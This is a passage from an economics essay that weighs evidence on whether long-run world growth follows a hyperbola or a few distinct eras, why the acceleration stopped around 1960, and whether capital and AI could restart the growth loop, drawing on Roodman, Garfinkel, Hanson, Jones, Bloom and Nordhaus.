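| 113 million | 0.033% | 0.088% |
| 170 million (Kremer) | 0.037% | 0.061% |
| 255 million | 0.042% | 0.034% |

If the world population in AD 1 was about 230 million, the average growth rate was the same before and after that date. With the highest estimate, growth slowed down. An error in the AD 1 figure changes the later growth rate more because it is spread over 1,500 years instead of 10,000. HYDE, a historical database for climate research, gives an uncertainty of 75% either way for AD 1, which allows anything from about 40 million to 300 million.

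Roodman tested how much errors of this kind affect his result. He scaled all his output figures down, and then up, by amounts that grew with their uncertainty, and his feedback exponent stayed between 0.49 and 0.62. His finding of acceleration from 10,000 BC to the present therefore holds even with large errors in the ancient data. But he moved all the old figures in the same direction, which is a different error from the one in the table. His estimate also draws on the surge of the last three centuries, which is part of both accounts.

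Garfinkel ran the more relevant regression, using population figures only up to 1700, and got a range of roughly −0.2 to 0.5 for the feedback exponent. That range includes zero, which would mean exponential growth, and its upper end is close to the exponent of about 0.5 that Roodman's model gives for population. Giving more weight to longer periods made the exponent significantly positive for most of the record, but mainly because of one observation, for 10,000 to 5000 BC, when farming began. Without it, he found no significant sign of acceleration until roughly the Industrial Revolution. So even if the figures were accurate, they would not settle whether growth was accelerating before 1700.

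### Evidence from radiocarbon dates

Archaeologists also estimate ancient populations by counting the remains, such as bones and charcoal, that radiocarbon dating assigns to each period. They assume that more people left more remains, and they correct for the fact that older remains are more likely to have disappeared.

Most of the series Garfinkel examined show a short, steep rise, which archaeologists often attribute to the start of intensive farming in the region. In many, the population then stays flat or declines. Averaged over a few thousand years, growth during these rises was about as fast as the usual estimates for AD 1 to 1500. This fits poorly with a growth rate that rises steadily with population. In later statistical work, one of Garfinkel's collaborators found the same pattern of a few jumps and long stagnation. China's population, for example, apparently stayed flat for thousands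 of years after farming arrived.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who debated the review with Garfinkel in its comments, doubted that the method works when people change how they live. Farmers leave different remains from foragers, so a jump in the count could reflect a change in habits. He also pointed out that a growth process with large random shocks produces spikes and plateaus in any one region even if its underlying trend is smooth. And he asked whether "intensive agriculture" meant anything more definite than the moment when output began to rise. Garfinkel wasn't sure. He estimated about a one in three chance that the radiocarbon series provide almost no evidence on the question.

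Garfinkel had also used genetic estimates of population size, but a commenter explained that these measure genetic diversity, which can shrink while the number of people grows, for example when one tribe replaces another. Garfinkel agreed that the estimates were probably no help.

### History as a few eras

The economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) offers the most developed alternative to the hyperbola. It models world output since two million BC as a series of eras, each with its own constant growth rate. A new, faster-growing way of making a living starts small, and total growth speeds up once it makes up a large part of the economy. One version of the model adds four exponentials, and the other blends three with a formula that lets each changeover be sudden or gradual.

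| Era | Doubling time, four terms | Largest part from | Doubling time, three terms | Largest part from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Both versions miss the data by less than 2% on average, while the best hyperbola misses by 10% and reaches infinity in 2004. This comparison overstates the case for distinct eras, because each version has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has at most three. Better evidence for them is that the four-term version, fitted only to data up to 1900, predicted 35-fold growth over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. Hanson's preferred three-term version predicted only 22-fold growth.

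Hanson then estimated how fast the economy would grow after another changeover. He added the growth of animal brains as an era before foraging, with a doubling time of 34 million years. In the three-term version, each era's doubling time is about 150 to 250 times shorter than the one before. Dividing the current era's 6.3 years by these ratios gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks for the next era, which he thought might begin within a century.

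Hanson called this estimate remarkably precise, but it rests on three ratios, one of which compares brains with economies. The four-term version gives a range from under three weeks to four years. Recent data also fit poorly with the preferred version, in which growth should be rising toward about 12% a year. World output took 19 years to double in the period ending in 2019, longer than the 15 years he gave as the current doubling time.

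### The Industrial Revolution as a one-off change

Garfinkel leans toward a looser version of the era view, in which growth before industry need not have followed any neat curve. In this version, a barrier then fell or a new feedback began within a few centuries. He cites the economic historian Robert Allen, who argues that expanding trade made English wages unusually high while coal was unusually cheap, so it was profitable to invent machines that saved labour and burned fuel. In Allen's account, this set off further invention, which later spread abroad.

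Geography gives this view some support. In Kremer's model, more people produce more ideas, but industrialization began in Britain, even though China was similarly advanced and had about 30 times as many people. Growth also varies enormously between modern countries for reasons unrelated to population, as in North and South Korea, which suggests that institutions can hold an economy back for a long time. Before industrialization, nearly all energy came from plants, as food, animal feed or firewood, which limited how much each person could produce.

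Christiano replied that a growth model with realistic shocks can be off by about 500 years, so it makes little difference to him which region industrialised first. China's population more than doubled in the eighteenth century, and he thought it might well have had its own industrial revolution within a few centuries. Garfinkel answered that most historians disagree and attribute this growth largely to new crops from the Americas and wider markets. By one set of estimates, Chinese industry shrank by half between 1600 and 1840. China's population had also doubled between 1000 and 1200, on McEvedy and Jones's figures, without a lasting takeoff.

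Christiano argued that Garfinkel's long list of differences between farming and industrial societies counts against his view that growth changed suddenly. If growth depends on energy, schooling, law, finance and attitudes to commerce, it would have sped up gradually unless all of them shifted at about the same time. Garfinkel thinks they did shift together, and that one change may have set off others, though he finds the existing explanations of this unsatisfying. Any jump in total output is also hard to interpret. The economic historian Anton Howes pointed out that a great improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would barely have shown in the total, because most of the economy was farming.

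### What to believe when the data are poor

If the ancient figures are close to worthless, much depends on which account seemed more likely beforehand. Christiano argued that continuous acceleration starts out more likely because it is simpler. An era model needs a separate growth rate for each era and a date for each change. Even someone who thinks history probably had eras must spread that belief over all the possible rates and dates, so any particular version starts with a low probability. Christiano also thought the idea of separate revolutions came from the same sort of guesswork that Garfinkel rejects in the population figures. Growth clearly sped up between 1500 and 2000, where the data are best, and Christiano thought three exponentials fit that acceleration terribly.

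In his view, discarding the figures for AD 1 to 1500 therefore removes one piece of support for continuous acceleration and otherwise returns us to the view we held before considering them. He accepted that we should be less certain as a result.

Garfinkel answered that a one-off change need not look like two exponentials added together, especially as it spreads from country to country. The figures for 1500 to 1800 are still rough for most of the world, and crops from the Americas boosted population in a way that may never recur. He also found it hard to believe that one short equation could describe foraging, farming and industrial economies. He gave historians' accounts and the differences between countries at least as much weight as simplicity, and concluded that the two views were about equally plausible.

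Christiano and Garfinkel disagree partly about how to count evidence. Christiano expects growth to speed up once every few doublings of output, whereas Garfinkel's basic regression gives no extra weight to periods with more doublings. World population doubled about five times in the 10,000 years before AD 1, while world output doubled more than six times between 1820 and 2019. By Christiano's count, the last two centuries therefore provide more evidence than those ten millennia, and a long ancient period without acceleration is only weak evidence against his view. The same method gives a lot of weight to the recent slowdown, and he acknowledged that decades of stagnation make further stagnation more likely.

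Roodman objected that Garfinkel had often tested whether the feedback exponent was 1, as in Kremer's simplest model. Any exponent above zero produces a singularity, so evidence against 1 leaves open whether the exponent is above zero. Roodman also objected that neither Garfinkel nor most earlier writers had specified what kind of errors they expected. If population is modeled as a curve plus an error, with no limits on the error, every curve fits the data. The model becomes testable when the researcher specifies how the errors should behave, for example that a figure above the curve should not make the next one more likely to be above it.

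Garfinkel accepted both points. He said he would call accurate data up to 1700 consistent with hyperbolic growth only if the estimated exponent was not significantly below 0.5, and he did not treat meeting that requirement as proof. He still defended his focus on early data because he wanted to test Kremer's explanation of the Industrial Revolution. Every theory includes a rise in growth during the Revolution, but only Kremer's requires a steady rise beforehand. Someone extrapolating the trend has no reason to discard the modern data.

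The long regressions seem limited in what they can show. Garfinkel points out that if growth had been zero until 1700 and a steady 2% a year since, a regression on the whole record would still find an exponent significantly above zero, as hyperbolic growth predicts. Roodman thought this gave Kremer too little credit, because Kremer had checked whether his errors behaved randomly, but such a check has little statistical power when the early figures are guesses.

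### How Roodman's model did against history

Roodman tested his model at a series of dates from 1600 to 2019. For each date, he fitted the model only to earlier data, simulated many possible futures, and recorded the percentile at which actual output fell among them. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th, even though the fit by then included the earlier surge. All four observations since 1990 were at low percentiles. High and low results thus cluster in time, whereas a correct model would produce 14 percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100 in no particular order. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth departed from the earlier pattern.

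This test is harder than the one Roodman's model passed, because in that one the simulated paths from 10,000 BCE spread very widely and he had fitted the model to the same history. When he extended the data back to one million BCE, the fitted model gave a 98% probability that humanity would never take off. One set of constants apparently cannot describe both the long period of almost no growth and the recent rise.

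Roodman told Garfinkel that growth may well speed up in episodes, and he gave significant weight to the possibility that all of them are in the past. But he knew of no simple equation that would produce such episodes. Taken literally, Hanson's sum of exponentials implies that the beginnings of modern industry already existed two million years ago, growing at the same rate as today but too small to notice.

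### The straight line and the chosen end date

The most persuasive chart of continuous acceleration shows world output since 10,000 BCE following a nearly straight line. Both axes are logarithmic, and the horizontal axis measures the years left until a date in the near future. Roodman used 2047, the median explosion date in his fitted model. Hanson drew a similar chart with 2050 and called the date somewhat arbitrary.

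The choice of date matters because it determines how far the chart stretches recent history. The years from 1820 to 2019 take up about a third of the axis when counting back from 2047, but only about a sixth when counting back from 2200, which makes the same growth look much steeper. If the date was chosen to best fit the data, a straight line is weaker evidence because that choice helped produce it. Errors are also hard to see on the logarithmic vertical axis. Output rose about 46,000-fold, so a figure that is wrong by a factor of two moves by only 6% of the chart's height.

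The straight line is weak evidence of feedback, because an economy without feedback can produce a similar one. Suppose output grew by 0.05% a year until 1750 and by 2% a year after that, with no feedback. If output is plotted against the years left until 2047 for thirteen dates between 10,000 BC and 2019, spaced more closely toward the present, a straight line accounts for about 94% of the variation. Its slope implies a feedback exponent of 0.6, close to Roodman's 0.55. The points fall in runs, first on one side of the line and then on the other, so a test of the errors is more informative than the look of the chart.

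The implied date of infinite output also depends on the period used. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* extrapolated De Long's series and found that growth between AD 500 and 1000 implied infinite output around 2100, while growth between 1300 and 1950 implied it in the late twentieth century. Hanson's other chart plots the growth rate against the level of output, which requires no end date. It looks much noisier, and he thought it resembled a staircase.

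Ron Nielsen, an Australian researcher, believes that the data are hyperbolic and that the apparent stagnation followed by a takeoff is an illusion. When the feedback exponent is 1, the reciprocal of population falls along a straight line, which can be checked without first choosing an end date. In *Changing the Direction of the Economic and Demographic Research*, Nielsen (2017) plots Maddison's population figures this way and finds a straight line. He is right that any hyperbola looks flat and then vertical on ordinary axes, so a chart of that shape is not evidence of a break.

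Nielsen's own analysis contains breaks, however. His straight line begins in AD 1000 and leaves out AD 1, which he places in a separate transition from a fast hyperbola to a slower one between about 500 BC and AD 500. For Africa he joins two hyperbolas at 1870, and growth is so much faster after the join that the change is hard to distinguish from a takeoff. With enough joins, hyperbolas could fit almost any rising record. He also takes Maddison's figures at face value, though the early ones rest largely on the *Atlas*.

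In *Modelling singularities in macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) fit hyperbolas to population since AD 1000 and output since AD 700. The modern surge dominates both periods, so a good fit provides little evidence about earlier millennia. The three authors also find that the number of US patents grew exponentially, at a lower rate after about 1860 than before, which is not what one would expect if invention were speeding up.

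### Another jump remains possible

The era view doesn't imply that growth will stay steady, though doubts about the hyperbola are sometimes taken as reassurance that it will. Garfinkel thought that two past jumps, taken alone, would suggest a better than even chance of at least one more. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* argues that Hanson's eras and Roodman's curve both leave room for explosive growth this century, though the case is somewhat weaker with eras. Two jumps are a very small sample, and a third might not resemble them.

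The era view gives less support to the techno-capital loop. If growth is steady within each era, reinvesting output in better technology enlarges the economy without raising its growth rate, and the speed-up comes from rare changes in how people produce things. Hanson suggests that the loop could still operate if a larger economy makes more attempts at finding a faster way to grow, so that each era's growth hastens the next jump. This feedback would work through a few discoveries, whose dates nobody could predict from a growth curve.

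## Why growth stopped accelerating: fewer births and harder ideas

Growth in world population and output has not sped up since about 1960, whether the earlier acceleration was smooth or came in a few jumps. If a loop of people and ideas drove that acceleration, part of the loop must have weakened. The two main candidate explanations are that extra output stopped leading to extra people in richer societies, and that each further gain in technology came to need more researchers than the last.

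### From more food to fewer children

Before industrialisation, a better plough or a new crop mostly fed more people instead of making each person richer. In Kremer's model, those extra people had more ideas, which in turn allowed the population to grow further. The link between better technology and population growth broke during the demographic transition, the change from large families to small ones that has accompanied rising incomes in most of the world. Parents could afford more children than their grandparents could, but chose to have fewer. Women had more than five children on average in the 1960s and now have about 2.3, according to Our World in Data.

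World population growth peaked at 2.3% a year in 1963, according to the current United Nations figures reported in Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*, rather than at Roodman's 2.1% in 1968. The exact year matters little, because growth stayed above 2% throughout 1963–70 in the World Bank series behind FRED's *Population Growth for World*. StatisticsTimes' *World population* gives 0.83% for 2026. Output growth is roughly population growth plus growth in income per person, so this decline alone would cut world output growth by well over one percentage point, even if it had no effect on ideas.

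The blogger Scott Alexander argued in 2019 that slower population growth also slowed the production of new ideas, and that this ended the acceleration. His Slate Star Codex essay *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* plots how long the world economy took to double through history. The doubling time falls along a roughly straight line that would reach zero, meaning infinite growth, in the early twenty-first century, but it stops falling around 1960. Alexander reasons that technological progress depends on the number of people who might invent something, so once population stopped growing hyperbolically, technology and output could no longer do so either. He calls the essay very speculative and credits most of its good ideas to Christiano.

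In this account, total output stayed on trend through the Industrial Revolution. But technology began to improve faster than population could grow, as in Kremer's full model, so output growth began to raise incomes rather than only population. Machines did some of the work that a larger population would have done, but, as Alexander writes, "tractors can't invent things," so they added to output without adding to the supply of inventors.

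Alexander's chart, like Roodman's and Hanson's, shows time as years before a chosen date, in his case 2020. He reports a similar pattern when he plots doubling times against output, so the slowdown doesn't depend on the choice of date. His account implies that countries where families shrank earlier should have stopped following the hyperbola earlier. He thinks Britain fits, because its output roughly followed a hyperbola between 1650 and 1850 and had departed from it by about 1900, some sixty years before world output did. But he judged these curves by eye, and many rising series look like part of a hyperbola over two centuries.

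The timing is a bigger problem. A child born in 1965 would hardly have joined a laboratory before the late 1980s, so falling birth rates cannot have reduced the number of researchers in the 1960s or 1970s, and that number rose quickly. Alexander mentions that a growing share of people became researchers and that discoveries became harder once people had made the easy ones, but he doesn't measure either effect.

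### How many researchers steady growth needs

Charles Jones, whose equation Kremer used to let ideas get harder to find, set out a theory of both effects in 1995. With A for the stock of ideas, measured by how productive they make people, and L for the number of researchers, his equation is

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here δ (delta) is a constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

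growth rate of A = δL^λ A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers repeating one another's work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only about 1.4 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, a team of fixed size can raise A by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, that percentage halves each time A doubles, and if β is 3, it falls to an eighth of its previous value.

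With a fixed number of researchers, this is the general growth equation with a feedback exponent of −β. Any β above zero therefore makes growth slow down. To keep it steady, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, which requires

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of L

Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. Research inside the economy produces the new ideas, but steady progress needs a steadily growing number of researchers.

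Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, puts β at about 3 for the United States economy if λ is 1. If the number of researchers then grows by 3% a year, ideas grow by 1% a year. After about 70 years, A has doubled and there are eight times as many researchers, but each one adds only an eighth as much to the growth rate, so growth is still 1%. The table shows what the equation gives if the number of researchers stops growing at this rate.

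| Number of researchers | Growth of A at first | After 33 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing by 3% a year | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Slows to 1% a year | 1% | 0.64% | 0.44% |
| Stops growing | 1% | 0.50% | 0.25% |
| Doubles at once, then grows by 3% a year | 2% | 1.23% | 1.03% |

In the last row, a huge increase in research doubles the growth rate, but half of that gain is gone within 14 years. Growth eventually returns to 1%, with A about 26% higher than it would otherwise have been. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) reaches the same result in a model with capital, where more intensive research raises the long-run level of output, possibly after a substantial burst of growth, but not the long-run growth rate.

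The theory also explains why incomes kept growing after population growth slowed. US income per person has risen by about 2% a year since 1950, and Jones estimates how much each cause contributed.

| Cause | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More people working in research | |
| – because a larger share of workers did research | 0.7 |
| – because the population grew | 0.3 |
| More years of schooling | 0.5 |
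| Better use of talent and resources | 0.3 |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 |

The better use of talent came largely from less discrimination against women and Black Americans. Capital grew in step with output, so it gets no separate share of growth. Jones calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and he had to assume a value for λ/β to separate the two research figures.

Population growth therefore accounts for less than a fifth of the total. The other causes all have limits, since people can't spend their whole lives at school and no more than 100% of workers can do research. If these causes reached their limits and the labour force kept growing by 1% a year, growth in income per person would fall to about 0.3% a year. That could take a long time because, as Jones points out, many talented people in China and India, and many women everywhere, have never had the chance to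 become inventors. But his account oddly implies that several unrelated changes that can each happen only once added up to a nearly constant 2% a year for decades.

### Eighteen times as many researchers

The theory depends on β being above zero. Bloom, Jones and colleagues tested this in many parts of the economy in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They defined research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. They generally calculated that number by dividing research and development (R&D) spending by the wage of highly skilled workers, so that higher pay would not count as more research. If β were zero and researchers did not duplicate more of one another's work, research productivity would stay constant, so a field with ten times as many researchers would grow ten times as fast.

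Moore's law is their best-known case. The number of transistors on a chip grew by a steady 35% a year, doubling every two years, while companies such as Intel, Samsung and TSMC put more and more research into keeping up that pace. By 2014 the effective number of researchers was 18 times what it had been in 1971, so research productivity had fallen by about 7% a year. If β were zero, the extra research would have made chip density double about every six weeks by 2014.

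| Technology | Rate of improvement | Rise in research effort | Estimated β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | 35% a year, steady | 18-fold | 0.2 |
| Crop yields, 1969–2009 | about 1.5% a year, steady | 6-fold to 24-fold | 6 to 7 for corn and soybeans |
| US productivity since the 1930s | steady or falling | about 20-fold | 3 |

The crops were corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat. For medicine, Bloom and colleagues compared the fall in deaths from cancer and heart disease with the research on those diseases. They also looked at data from individual firms. β was above zero in nearly every case.

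Chips have the lowest β because they improved so much, even though their research productivity fell quickly. A β of 0.2 means that each doubling of chip density raised the research needed for the next doubling by only about 15%. For the economy as a whole, each doubling of productivity raises the research needed for the next one eightfold. Moore's law is therefore an unusually favourable case of technical progress and a poor guide to the rest of the economy.

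*Making AI Inevitable* (2025) cites the finding that research productivity across the economy halves about every 13 years, and uses it against people who expect AI to transform the pace of progress. But that figure describes progress per researcher, so the overall pace of progress can still hold steady or increase if the number of researchers grows fast enough.

Moore's law alone is not evidence of a technology that improves itself. If chips had helped engineers design better chips, with nothing holding them back, transistor density would have grown at a rising rate. Instead, it grew at a steady rate while research effort rose 18-fold, which could have happened simply because companies hired more engineers each year to solve harder problems. Some feedback was probably at work, but it was too weak to make progress accelerate even with all the extra people.

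Research effort on chips grew by almost 7% a year, many times faster than the world's population. One industry can sustain this growth for decades by hiring people from other industries, but the whole economy cannot.

The estimate for the whole economy also raises doubts about whether larger families would restart the old loop. In Kremer's model, with α at two-thirds and λ at 1, the feedback exponent for population is 1 − β/3. If β is 3, the exponent is zero, so growth would be exponential even if all extra output went to supporting a larger population. Kremer's data gave an exponent of about 1. The comparison is rough because Kremer and Jones measure technology differently, but it suggests that the loop may have weakened at two points and that fixing only one would not restart it.

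### Disputes over what has become harder

Some critics reject measuring progress in percentages. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* discusses an estimate that doubling chip density now takes 25 times as many researchers as in 1970. It questions why this should be surprising, since 25 doublings had already made chips about 32 million times as dense. If progress is measured by transistors added, each researcher now achieves more than a million times as much as in 1970.

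This is a fair point for chips, where β is below 1 and an improvement of fixed size gets easier as technology advances. But it doesn't support the accelerationist claim, which requires the percentage rate to rise. It also fails for the economy as a whole, where, as Jones notes, a β of 3 means that even improvements of fixed size have become harder.

Counting researchers is difficult too. Jones suspects that official figures miss a lot of research, such as the work of starting a new kind of company. If firms have moved informal tinkering into official R&D departments, the measured rise in research effort is overstated, though relabelling would have to be very widespread to explain a 20-fold increase. Or perhaps ideas are no harder to find, and the additional researchers mostly duplicate one another's work. Steady growth alongside steadily rising research is enough to estimate only the ratio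 of λ to β, so it can't distinguish duplication from harder ideas. But long-run growth depends only on that ratio, so both explanations lead to the same forecast.

Bureaucracy may also waste the extra effort. *Against the Burden of Knowledge* compares science to a car that burns more fuel without going faster, either because it is climbing a hill (ideas are harder to find) or because its engine is wearing out (badly designed institutions squander money). The essay acknowledges that an earlier post on the subject showed only that something is getting harder, not what. Cold Takes' *Why it matters if ideas get harder to find* argues that ideas naturally get harder to find and that no failure of culture is needed to explain the trend. Chip research supports this argument, because competing companies did much of it and had strong reasons to avoid waste. Bureaucracy could still matter a good deal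 in university science or medicine.

The most serious recent challenge to the claim that ideas are getting harder to find comes from research that measures ideas by counting patents. Bloom and colleagues infer new ideas from growth, so their method cannot distinguish a better seed that farmers never buy from a seed that nobody invented. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) instead followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years. They found that the average number of patents per unit of R&D had risen. Firms whose patents grew faster still had faster productivity growth, and the strength of this link was fairly steady. But the average growth of firms, after allowing for their patents, declined.

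*Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an Asterisk essay on a 2025 version of the study, describes a test of whether patents have become more trivial, which would be a simple explanation. Patents counted as breakthroughs if their text differed from that of earlier patents but resembled that of later ones. By that measure, firms produced three times as many breakthroughs per dollar of R&D as in 1977, yet the stock market value of the average patent had fallen.

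An essay in Asterisk attributes the slowdown to markets working less well. Productivity rises partly because better firms take customers from worse ones, and the essay cites research by the economist Ryan Decker and colleagues that found this process has weakened. Individual firms improved about as fast as before, but less productive firms gained market share. The cause is not settled, but possibilities include powerful incumbents, regulation and poor investment decisions.

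Patents are an imperfect count of ideas because firms also file them to block rivals or gain bargaining power, and a change in fashionable wording could make a patent look like a breakthrough. Among Bloom and colleagues' cases, the market explanation could account for slow growth in crop yields or in the whole economy, but hardly for chips, where density is an engineering measure and manufacturers sell their best designs quickly.

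*The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a US Census Bureau working paper on manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, offers a way to reconcile the two sides. It finds that R&D raised a firm's productivity by more than it used to, but that new technology also made rivals' technology obsolete sooner. Each firm can get a good return on its research while the economy as a whole gains less, because part of the new work only replaces earlier work. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists at least five measures of research productivity that do not move together, so studies that seem to contradict each other may be measuring different things.

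Research effort has risen without speeding up growth, and for the techno-capital loop that fact matters more than its cause. An idea that never raises output cannot pay for the next round of research, whether the obstacle is in the laboratory or in the market. The cause does affect what could restart the acceleration. If ideas are harder to find, many more researchers, human or artificial, could make up for it. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* suggests that if markets fail to reward good ideas, adding researchers may not remove the main constraint.

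## Whether capital can replace people in the loop

Now that the world is richer, extra output no longer leads to extra people, so the techno-capital loop needs something else that output can buy and that can do people's work. The natural candidate is capital, meaning the machines, buildings, software and computers that an economy produces and then uses to produce more. Companies can add computers much faster than parents can raise workers. Whether adding capital makes growth speed up depends on how much of people's work the machines can do.

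### Why more machines are not enough

Economists often start from a production function such as

Y = A K^θ L^(1−θ)

Y is output, A is technology, K is capital and L is the number of workers. The exponent θ (theta) is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. In a competitive economy it also equals the share of national income that goes to owners of capital, which is around 40% in the United States.

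With θ at 0.4 and the same workers and technology, doubling capital raises output by only 32%, because a second machine adds little for a worker already busy with the first. Machines also wear out, and replacement costs rise in proportion to their number. If people invest 20% of output and 5% of capital wears out each year, growth stops once capital equals four years of output, because all investment then goes to replacements. Doubling the investment rate would eventually raise output by 59%, after which growth would stop again. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) gives the general rule that reinvested capital can reach infinity by itself only if its exponent is above 1.

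If machines can do every job, output can buy labour too, in the form of more machines, which closes the loop. The production function becomes Y = AK, so doubling capital doubles output. The growth rate is A times the investment rate, minus the rate at which machines wear out, and it stays constant as long as A does. A fully automated economy with fixed technology therefore grows exponentially, without its growth rate rising.

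### The condition for acceleration

For growth to accelerate, technology has to improve as well, and the loop's output has to fund the research. Jones's idea equation from the previous section shows how strong the loop must be. Suppose machines can do research, so that output buys research effort, and output rises by 1%.

1. The extra output eventually supports 1% more capital, which raises output by θ%.
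2. It also pays for 1% more research. Because ideas get harder to find, this supports a level of technology only λ/β% higher, which raises output by the same percentage.
3. The loop gives back more than the original 1% if θ + λ/β is greater than 1.

Jones estimates that β is 3 for the United States when λ is 1, so research contributes a third to the sum, and growth accelerates if θ is above two-thirds. At today's θ of 0.4, the sum is 0.73, so growth would fade even if machines did all the research. If every job were automated, the sum would be 1.33 and growth would be hyperbolic. If land and other things that nobody can manufacture accounted for a tenth of output, the sum would still be 1.23. Kremer's model has the same condition, with people in place of machines.

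According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, growth explodes when each dollar spent on running AI ultimately returns more than a dollar of output. Stating this condition in percentages is safer, because an investment can return more than it cost even in an economy that grows at a steady rate.

Roodman illustrates the role of technology with a toy economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In the first generation, reinvestment doubles each input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. There is now four times as much to reinvest, so each input rises from 2 to 6 and output rises ninefold, to 36. In the next generation, output would grow 49-fold. With technology fixed, output would only have doubled each generation. The example favours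 the loop because it assumes that a unit of technology takes the same investment however advanced the economy is, which corresponds to a β of 1.

Roodman's model produces the collapse he warns of when he adds natural resources, which sunlight slowly replenishes and production uses up. In his simulation, which starts in the Stone Age, the slow build-up of resources brings the explosion forward by a thousand years. The booming economy then uses up resources much faster than sunlight restores them, and both resources and output collapse. But the model holds constant the damage done by each unit of output, and Roodman notes that people could change this, for example by switching to cleaner energy.

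Technology can also get more out of the same resources. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) calculates that the energy needed for a computer operation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers. He concludes that better use of materials can overcome the physical limits on accelerating growth. That is persuasive for computing, but the energy needed to make steel or grow food has not fallen nearly as much.

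### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus asked whether rapid progress in computing was about to speed up the whole economy. He estimates that the cost of a standard calculation fell by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2014. This need not raise total output much, because people still need food and other goods, and most production requires labour, energy and materials as well as computation.

The crucial number is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch to whatever becomes cheaper. The cheaper item's share of spending grows if the elasticity is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. The table shows what happens when machines multiply while labour stays fixed, in an economy that initially depends equally on both.

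| Quantity of machines | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Output, elasticity 1 | Output, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even infinitely many machines could only double output, but with an elasticity of 2, output eventually grows almost in proportion to the number of machines.

Nordhaus first tested whether demand could speed up growth. It would if people spent a growing share of their income on goods that quickly get cheaper, because fast-improving industries would then come to dominate the economy. He compared changes in price and spending across 89 categories of US consumption from 1929 to 2012. Categories whose prices fell fastest tended to take a slightly smaller share of spending, which slowed growth in total consumption by about 0.1% a year. Information technology was a partial exception,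 because its share rose as its prices fell, but its six categories showed no consistent pattern individually. Demand could not produce a singularity in any case, because the economy could grow at most as fast as its fastest industry.

Capital could replace people in production. In Nordhaus's model, technology makes capital more productive at a constant rate. If capital easily replaces labour, the economy gradually becomes information capital producing more information capital, and its growth is double exponential, as in Kurzweil's law. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital improving by 10% a year, growth exceeds the range of the chart after about 70 years. Workers' share of output shrinks towards zero, but output grows so fast that their wages are rising by 200% a year by year 80.

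The 70-year figure is an optimistic illustration. If capital accounts for 40% of output, a 10% yearly improvement in capital adds four percentage points to growth from the start, which is several times the actual growth rate of US productivity.

Nordhaus then checked six signs of an approaching singularity, which he defined as growth above 20% a year. Where a sign was positive, he extrapolated its trend to estimate when the singularity would arrive.

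| Sign of a singularity | US evidence | Result | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Elasticity close to 1 | Ambiguous | – |
| Productivity growth is rising | Peaked in the 1950s; 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative | – |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Up by almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Positive | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
| Capital is growing ever faster than output | Ratio of capital to output has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative | – |
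| Information capital is a growing share of all capital | Growing, especially intellectual property such as software | Positive | More than 100 years away |
| Official figures hide fast progress | No broad speed-up in industries outside information technology | Negative | – |

*Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, treats four of the six predictions as having the wrong sign, whereas Nordhaus's 2017 table has three negative results and an ambiguous one. The difference matters because the ambiguous test concerns substitution between capital and labour, on which the whole model depends. The positive results are also weak. Some economists attribute much of the rise in capital's share to housing or measurement errors, and computers and related equipment had recently become a smaller part of the capital stock.

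Nordhaus published a revised version in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* in 2021. According to *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of it, the revised tests also covered the price of capital and wage growth. The price of capital was falling only slowly outside computing, and wage growth was slowing. One commenter thought this kind of evidence put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below 50%, but objected that the tests used a fairly small amount of short-term data and assumed a very particular picture of technological change. The commenter also thought the recent stagnation should delay Roodman's explosion by at least 20 to 40 years.

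A bigger limitation is that Nordhaus measured how well past machines replaced labour. A loom or a spreadsheet takes over part of a job and leaves a person to do the rest. Nordhaus himself points out that going from two pilots to one doubles a pilot's productivity, while going from one to none makes it infinite. His tests are good evidence that no such change had spread through the economy by 2014, but they provide little evidence about what would happen if AI could do whole jobs.

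### The slowest task

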